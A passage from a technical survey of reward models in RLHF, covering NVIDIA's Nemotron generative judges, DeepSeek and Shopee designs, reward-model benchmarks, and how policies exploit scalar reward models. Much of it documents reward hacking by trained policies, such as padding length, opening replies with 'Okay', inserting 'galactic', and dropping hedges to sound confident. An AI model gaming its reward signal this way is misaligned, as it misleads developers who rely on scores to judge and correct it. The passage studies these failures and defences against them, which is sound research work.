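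Even with this reward model, prompts unlike its training data made policy training unstable and sometimes led to collapse, so the developers used only prompts from the preference data. RLHF raised the policies' scores on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, by 18 to 20 points, but lowered their scores on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as word limits, by 12 to 21 points. The developers attributed the drop partly to overlap between the training prompts and the test, and partly to a reward model that rewarded what people like over strict compliance. They suggested a large generative judge as a remedy and left it for future work.

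Nemotron 3 Nano, released in the same month, already used a generative judge. NVIDIA says generative judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. It cites earlier papers for this rather than its own comparison.

The judge began as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, of which it uses 22 billion for any one token. It reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about them, and scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, using the reward

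R = −10 · F − |h₁ − h₁\*| − |h₂ − h₂\*| − |k − k\*|

where h₁ and h₂ are the helpfulness scores, k is the ranking, the stars mark the reference labels, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A near miss thus earns more than a bad miss. Each training pair appeared in both orders to discourage position bias.

In policy training, an answer's reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. If the judge scores both answers in a comparison equally, the ranking k breaks the tie by adding 3.5 − k to the first score and subtracting it from the second. For two answers that both score 4, a ranking of 3 changes the scores to 4.5 and 3.5. Oddly, a ranking of 2 changes them to 5.5 and 2.5, a wider gap than if the judge had scored them 4 and 3.

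With the batch and text lengths assumed above, the new judge's ring of comparisons would take about 15% less arithmetic than scoring the same answers with the old scalar model. This is because the scalar model uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token, over three times as many as the judge uses. The judge would still be slower, and it needs far more memory.

The policy's reasoning also took more compute as it grew quickly during RLHF, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA added a small reward for reasoning and answers that were short compared with others in the group, and a bonus for the shortest if their quality was also among the best. This cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

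*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind of judge but compared every pair among 16 answers to get a more reliable reward. That takes 7.5 times as many comparisons per step as the ring, but training lasted only about 30 steps, for a total of about 461,000 comparisons. The full pipeline took more compute than this, because an earlier stage had already trained the policy to imitate several teachers, including one that had been through RLHF.

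The developers report that RLHF with this judge had a negligible effect on instruction following. That fits the hope expressed in *Nemotron-Cascade*, but the judge may not be the reason. The new run was also much shorter and added a KL penalty, and it trained the policy only in its reasoning mode because including the other mode had harmed instruction following.

For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the judge to follow written principles, as in *RLBFF*, and used those principles to steer the policy on matters such as safety and how it describes its identity. The judge supplied rewards during general reinforcement learning and again in a final RLHF stage. NVIDIA's documentation page *RLHF (Stage 3)* lists the hardware for the final stage as 72 machines with 576 GPUs in total. Of these, 32 machines generated answers and 8 ran NeMo Gym, the software that computes rewards. The page doesn't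 list where the judge ran, but it was probably on those eight machines, since another setting appears to specify eight parallel copies of it. If so, the judge used 64 GPUs, a quarter as many as the policy used to generate answers.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in their reward models, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reasoning judges reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a larger judge from Ultra, its largest model. It lists the judge at 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion used for each token, so each token takes 2.5 times as much compute as with the previous judge.

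The Ultra judge rewards a conversation specialist, not the final model, over several rounds of RLHF. The final model then learns from this and other specialists by distillation. Between rounds, the developers look for weaknesses and can adjust the judge's principles to address them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* training guide lists GB200 NVL72 systems as the hardware but covers only part of the production pipeline, so it does not show the judge's share of the cost.

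### DeepSeek and Shopee

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rejects scalar reward models. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative judge, using rubric-guided training data, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. DeepSeek says that a scalar model needs extensive human annotation, while this judge needs only a small, varied set, and that the policy's reasoning ability makes its scores more robust. It gives no measurements with these claims.

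Using one network for both jobs avoids keeping a second large model in memory, which may be one reason DeepSeek chose this design, although it does not say so. However, the policy may miss the same faults when judging as it does when writing.

Shopee, an online retailer based in Singapore, chose a much smaller judge for its CompassMax-V3 model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge for a policy in the hundred-billion range. Shopee trained the judge with GRPO on a fixed set of preferences and then froze it. Where a reference answer exists, the judge gives the policy's answer a reward of 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. This takes only one comparison per answer with a small model. But answers often tie when the reward has only two values, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that a large policy will exploit the weaknesses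 of a small judge. Shopee says it chose the format because a reward model should understand why one answer is better, not merely pick it.

### Stated reasons and guesses

The developers' stated reasons for choosing a judge are better generalisation, less reward hacking, less human annotation and criteria they can change without retraining. None of the developers cites lower running costs.

A more practical reason may be that many of the strongest open models now reason before they answer, and these can be a poor base for a scalar reward model. When the Nemotron-Cascade developers built one from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode, it scored 46.4% on RewardBench. An older Qwen2.5 model of the same size, which does not reason, scored 93.2%. A developer starting from a recent reasoning model might therefore find it easier to train a judge. NVIDIA also makes the GPUs that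 its judges run on, so it may be less concerned than others about the extra computation.

These pipelines are a narrow sample because five of the seven language models come from NVIDIA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the reward models behind their current products, so it is unclear whether they have made the same change.

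## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by static accuracy, which is how often a model agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. Measuring it takes a few thousand judgements and no policy training, but it is only a proxy for how good a policy the reward model will produce. Static accuracy predicts a reward model's performance fairly well in best-of-n sampling, but much less well in reinforcement learning.

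### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Task | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Prefer the better of two answers | Chat, safety and reasoning |
| RewardBench 2 | Find the one good answer among four | Factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic |
| RM-Bench | Prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, in varying styles | Small errors, resistance to style |
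| JudgeBench | Choose the correct one of two answers to a hard question | Recognising correct answers |
| RMB | Compare pairs, and pick the best of several answers | Agreement with human or AI preferences |
| PPE | Predict human votes, and find answers that pass an automatic check | Human preference and correctness, separately |

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, and by 2025 several open models scored around 90% on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are previously unpublished questions from real chat users, so reward models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Random guessing scores 25% on the new benchmark, compared with 50% on the original, and models score about 20 points lower on average.

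One category, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise, a policy could learn that "red" is better than "green".

RM-Bench takes a correct and an incorrect answer from GPT-4o and writes each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hardest comparisons pair a correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one.

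*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced PPE, a benchmark designed to predict the results of policy training. Newer benchmarks, such as *RMGAP* (2026) and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), test whether reward models can adapt to differing preferences.

*Skill-RM* (2026) compares the two formats. Its own judge is a general Qwen3.5 model that follows a packaged set of evaluation instructions, called a skill.

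| Reward model | Format | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Skill-RM, 27B | Judge | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM, 122B | Judge | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning judge | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |

The best scalar model scores almost as high as the best judge on average, despite being much smaller. It also beats a scalar model nearly nine times its size, probably because of its carefully checked training data.

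Models with similar average scores can have different strengths. In the tests of Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat this scalar model on mathematics (89.8% to 77.6%) but lost at recognising answers that stay on topic (80.5% to 98.4%). Small judges are much weaker. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 56.5% on RewardBench 2, and 51.3% when it used rubrics generated by a model of the same size.

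Scores on the same benchmark often differ between papers. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' tests, 71.2% in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, and 90.1% in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *R-Align* leaves out the Ties subset and splits each set of four answers into three pairs, as does *RM-OPD* (2026). Judging pairs is easier, because a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four answers only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

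### Comparing the formats on fixed answers

Most leaderboard entries differ in data and base model as well as format. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) controlled for both by training a scalar model and an answer-only pairwise judge from the same Llama model on the same 400,000 preference pairs. It tested the two models on held-out pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

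| Reward model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Answer-only judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The scalar model did better on familiar data and the judge did better on unfamiliar data, at both 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that a score layer overfits more easily, while the judge's harder task forces it to learn something more general. Another possible reason is that the judge is given both answers at once. Adding a text-generation loss to the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's training raised its RewardBench score to 77.4%, closing more than half of the gap with the judge, but the same change lowered the 3-billion-parameter scalar model's score.

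GRAM is a judge with two extra features. Before seeing any preference labels, it learns to write two answers to each prompt. It then trains on softened labels, which give the preferred answer a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for "A" and "B", and A is the preferred answer, the loss is

−log σ(d) + ε · d

This loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large gaps. With ε at 0.1, as in the paper, training stops widening the gap between the two answers' scores once it reaches about 2.2. The capped labels in *Constitutional AI* had a similar effect on a scalar model, so the technique does not require a reward model that outputs text.

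In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, small scalar models scored higher than small reasoning judges. Over seven test sets, three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65.7% to 68.7%, while three trained reasoning judges with 7 billion parameters averaged 57.6% to 64.8%. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters reached 71.8%, and judges with 32 billion parameters reached 70.1% to 73.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges improve more with size than scalar models do.

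The base models may explain much of this gain. Without any judge training, the base model with 7 billion parameters averaged 52.1% and the one with 32 billion averaged 66.7%, a larger gap than the one between the trained judges of those sizes. Scalar models can also improve a lot with size. Malik and colleagues report that the Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 score 74.7% with 3 billion parameters and 84.1% with 8 billion.

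Scalar models may also benefit from better pre-training. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, developed POLAR, which first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. Its pre-training loss is

−log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

where one model wrote a₁ and a₂ and another wrote b. This needs no human labels, so the data can grow as large as the developers can afford. Human rankings then teach POLAR which differences matter. During policy training it reads a reference answer and scores how close the policy's answer comes to it.

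With 7 billion parameters, POLAR correctly predicted human preferences for 81.0% of science and technology prompts and 85.5% of creative writing prompts, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the earlier models it was tested against. Training with POLAR raised a Llama policy's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. However, POLAR has a large advantage because it is given a reference answer. To check how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", POLAR only has to compare the answer with a reference that gives the right number, while an ordinary scalar model has to judge the answer without one.

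### From accuracy to results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n sampling. An 8-billion-parameter policy generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations, including mathematics, code and factual questions, and each reward model selected one. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. This correlation is strong, but the two tasks are very similar, since both involve picking a good answer from a fixed set.

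RewardBench 2 ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a gap of nearly 19 points in reward model accuracy made little difference to the policy.

Some of the most accurate reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

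Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question with a known true reward. They trained ten scalar models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For each pair they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

( J(π_proxy) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π_gold) − J(π₀) )

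Here J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies trained on the proxy and on the gold model. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The reward models in this experiment differed by their share of flipped labels. Real reward models probably differ in less orderly ways, so accuracy may predict policy quality even less well for them.

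Reward models with similar average accuracy can also perform very differently when used to select responses. The judge that Wang and colleagues trained with human critiques was only two or three points more accurate than the same judge trained on verdicts alone. When each judge chose among eight solutions to coding problems, the choices of the critique-trained judge passed 86.0% of the time and those of the verdict-only judge passed 75.0%. The policy averaged 77.1% without selection, so using the verdict-only judge lowered the pass rate.

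### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specially trained reasoning judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size. The last two rows show how often a correct verdict came with the wrong reasons.

| Measure | Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
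| Wrong reasons | Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Wrong reasons | RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. Answers that were much longer than the reference also got −1. The reward rose steadily under both judges, but the policy's average score on science, code, instruction following and general tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

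A judge's correct verdict can still teach a policy the wrong thing. In an example from the paper, a user says they froze during a presentation. One answer expresses sympathy and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge picks the first answer, but because of the bullet points. A policy trained with this judge would learn to use more bullet points rather than to show more sympathy.

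To detect such cases, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, based on the known preference or on human comments. It then checked whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive points. Lai and colleagues combine the results into a fidelity score,

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across all the judges used to train policies, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average score, depending on the benchmark. Fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with that score.

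These correlations come from only a handful of policies, and the collapsed one affects them strongly. The paper's figures for the six judges other than RRM-32B give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better on each benchmark, but by a much smaller margin.

Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that required both a correct verdict and matching reasons. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way produced a policy that averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for a judge trained on verdicts alone and 59.1 for the untrained judge. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 achieved with the untrained judge. When the reward also required matching reasons, the policy scored 59.7. The policies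 improved on the starting policy mainly in chat, while their mathematics and science scores mostly fell slightly.

The fidelity score, which checks a judge's reasons, may partly measure similarity to Gemini, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Gemini 3 Pro agreed well with human annotators, but on only 53 cases. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found wrong reasons behind 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared its critiques directly with human ones and found 26%. A judge's written reasons also may not have determined its verdict. Scalar models give no reasons, so the score cannot be used to compare the two formats.

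### Why accuracy can mislead

A reward model with purely random errors would be fairly harmless. Wen and colleagues describe this case as r = r* + z, where r* is the true reward and z is independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the share of any gain in the proxy that is real is

d = Var(r*) / ( Var(r*) + Var(z) )

and accuracy on random pairs is ½ + arcsin(√d)/π. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine tenths. The true reward keeps rising as the proxy rises, only more slowly. In their best-of-n experiments, however, some reward models led to a falling true reward while others of similar accuracy did not, so random noise cannot be the whole explanation.

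A policy can exploit some reward model errors much more easily than others. Suppose a reward model gives extra points to any answer that ends with an offer of further help, and this causes an error in 2% of test pairs. The model could still be 98% accurate, but the policy could raise its reward by adding the offer to every answer. A model with random errors in a quarter of pairs would score far lower on the benchmark but give the policy no such pattern to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that such weaknesses mattered more than RewardBench scores.

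Training the policy also changes which answers the reward model scores. Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on the policy's own answers did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of results. The correlation between the two rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. However, they sampled the answers before training, so the test did not include answers the policy would later learn to write.

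The quality of the test answers mattered more. PPO results were easiest to predict from comparisons between very good and middling answers, and best-of-n results from comparisons between middling and poor ones. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers than best-of-n does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring answers affect the policy more than errors elsewhere.

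Finally, benchmarks usually compare answers from different models, which often differ in length and style as well as quality. In policy training, the reward model has to distinguish between similar answers from one policy, and by a wide enough margin for the policy to learn from. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how much the choice of answers matters. For 14 reward models, they drew up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem and let the reward model choose the best. They then compared the resulting proxy curve, g, with the true curve, f, as the number of answers grew:

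γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f

A γ of zero means the proxy and the true reward rise together. Kim and colleagues tried 16 test designs and measured how much of the variation in γ each explained. The table shows four of the designs, with ranges over two policies and two versions of the true reward.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 1–3% |
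| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | 32–41% |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 60–82% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 84–94% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics, and the second resembles RM-Bench. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of GPT-4o's versions, so a reward model could often recognise the correct answer by its length. Using many models helps when the correct and incorrect answers come from the same mixture, because a reward model then can't infer which answer is correct from its source.

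### What a useful test would include

A useful test would have several answers per prompt, with good and bad ones from the same sources and similar in length. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of test answers, having more answers per prompt usually helped more than having more prompts. Some of the answers should be very good, and some should come from the policy late in training. The test should use the reward model exactly as training will. If a judge will rate answers one at a time, its accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how often its ratings will tie.

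The next step is to run best-of-n sampling with a growing number of answers, n, and a separate measure of quality. If quality falls as n grows, as it did on the coding problems, the reward model has errors that a policy could exploit. This test takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 model calls to measure γ for one reward model. A benchmark optimised to predict γ can also become worse at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another, less closely tied to γ, explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results.

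Best-of-n sampling also cannot find answers that the starting policy almost never writes. This limitation applies to the experiment behind PPE, which has the most direct measure of quality. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, for each of 8,000 prompts, nine reward models each chose among 16 answers from a Llama model. DPO then trained a separate policy on each reward model's choices, and people compared the policies in 12,190 votes. But all the training answers came from the original model, so the reward models never scored answers from the policies trained on their choices.

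Developers therefore still need to do a short reinforcement learning run with the intended policy and prompts, and to assess the policy with an evaluator that was not used in training. The run should continue well past the first improvement, because RRM-32B's reward kept rising while the policy trained with it got worse. For a reasoning judge, developers can also compare its reasons with human critiques during the run, even when its verdicts are correct.

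## How do policies exploit scalar reward models?

A scalar reward model is trained on a limited set of answers. In that set, longer answers may usually be better, so a score that rises with length will rank most pairs correctly. The data don't show the length at which longer answers stop being better. Policy optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more probable regardless of why they score highly, and the policy drifts towards answers so long that extra text makes them worse.

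Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the gold score's eventual fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, because purely random errors would only have slowed the score's rise. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

One published example of best-of-n sampling uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, so the decline in gold score shows clearly only in averages over many prompts.

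### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( α − β · d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d )

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own α and β. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, but larger models had a lower β. The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

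For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. These values are illustrative, but the curve has the shape Gao and colleagues found.

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
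| 148 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at α²/4β, when d = α/2β. Beyond that point, the proxy score gains another 1.40 while the gold score loses a third of what it had gained, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress. Halving β would double the peak's height and move it to d = 4, but reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

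Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach either the peak or the decline, so a safe divergence limit for one method is a poor guide to the limit for the other. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, but this may not hold for today's policies, because NVIDIA reported that its larger policies increasingly exploited their reward models.

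### Do newer reward models show the same curve?

Policies exploited scalar reward models in both tasks studied in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps against Bradley–Terry reward models, one for counselling replies and one for short stories, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. Both reward scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

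Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its 30,000 training examples, each contrasting a good reply with one that used a known exploit. Test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained with the repaired model went through the same rise and fall, mostly with new exploits.

More data does raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that

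gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of training comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit, so once the comparisons run out of information, a larger KL budget buys nothing. In their experiments, the peak gold score did grow roughly with √(log M). By that rule, a developer who has gone from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would need about 1.2 billion to gain as much again. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training, and for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted nearly as well.

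Making a scalar reward model larger does not by itself prevent exploitation either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

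Some flawed reward models do not produce a peak in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same in every score does no harm, while other errors can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Length, and what takes its place

The best-documented exploit is length. *ODIN* (2024) trained an ordinary scalar model on human preferences. The model was right on 86.8% of test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and on 39.3% where they preferred the shorter one. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%, not far above the 66% from always choosing the longer answer.

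*ODIN* tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. In place of one score row, the model has two, which give a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L from the same hidden state. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum, and training adds the term

|ρ( r_Q, L )| − ρ( r_L, L )

where L is the answer's length and ρ the correlation within a batch. This pushes everything related to length into r_L. A further term keeps the two rows at right angles, and policy training then uses r_Q alone.

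The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, and accuracy dropped by about one point. GPT-4 and a small group of student raters both preferred answers from the resulting policies to answers of similar length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But when the shorter answer in a pair was better, the new reward model still chose it only 45.4% of the time, so removing the overall correlation did not eliminate length bias.

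Later developers curated their preference data to reduce length bias, and some overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five scalar models compare wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either about 170 or 480 words long. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, while several of the newest models chose it less often when it was long.

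Fein and colleagues also found a strong preference for confident answers. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%, and all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the stylistic features that can also raise a score.

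These biases are connected, so suppressing one can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy.

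Hedges add words, and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop them. This explains the policy's confidence better than its lost accuracy, some of which may come from having less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

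Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or merely relocated, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set, because the outcome depends on where the policy moves afterwards. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the trained policy. They surveyed 30 published bias fixes, and none came with enough reported evidence to show that the bias had gone.

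### What a single number hides

A single score, such as 1.9, does not show how much the answer's facts, length and confident tone each contributed. Developers can edit one feature of an answer and watch the score change, but they have to suspect that feature first, and few would have thought of testing for the word "galactic". Some exploits are also invisible in any single answer, such as opening with "Okay", which is harmless unless most replies begin that way.

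Baldo and colleagues use a language model during training to look for repeated behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores and adds at most one penalty to a list. A smaller judge checks each new answer against the list and subtracts 0.5 for every match. With this method, the final score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 on the counselling benchmark and 60.5 instead of 54.8 on the writing benchmark.

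GLM 5.2 also graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but the advantage held when another model, Kimi-K3, did the grading. The method can suppress an exploit only after it has appeared in several answers. It also adds a generative judge to the training loop, which policies can exploit too.

A scalar reward doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that GRPO treats every score in a group as equally reliable, and reports less reward hacking when the reward model also estimates its uncertainty.

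### Ensembles

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, and another 0.3, 2.2 and 3.8. The second answer has the higher average, 2.1 against 1.9, but its scores vary so much that at least one model must be badly wrong. Developers can use the lowest score as the reward, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average, and either rule can rank the first answer higher.

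*ODIN* cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Disagreement among the members can reveal only the errors they do not share. If all of them learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will all score a padded answer highly, and the ensemble will reward it.

### Changing what the score layer reads

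Other defences target the hidden state from which the score layer computes the score. Training a new score layer can distort the language knowledge in that state, so GRM, a family of scalar models from 2024, keeps the text-generation layer and continues to train it alongside the score layer. The extra text-generation loss acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting. The evidence is mixed. In the *GRAM* experiments described earlier, a text-generation loss helped a scalar model with 8 billion parameters on unfamiliar data and hurt one with 3 billion. In *HARVE*'s tests, a 3-billion-parameter GRM model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the attack removed hedges.

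Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead limit how much the score layer can know about an answer. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short code S and maximises

I( S; Y ) − β · I( X; S | Y )

where X is the pair of answers, Y the human preference, and I mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the preference. The second charges for any other detail that the code retains. In practice, the model adds random noise to the code and pays a penalty for codes that stray far from a standard normal distribution, so a feature survives only if it earns its cost in better predictions.

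Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 identified as exploitative lay far from the initial policy's answers in this compressed space. During policy training, they therefore subtract a penalty proportional to that distance from the reward. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording as long as its answers stay close to the initial policy's in the compressed space.

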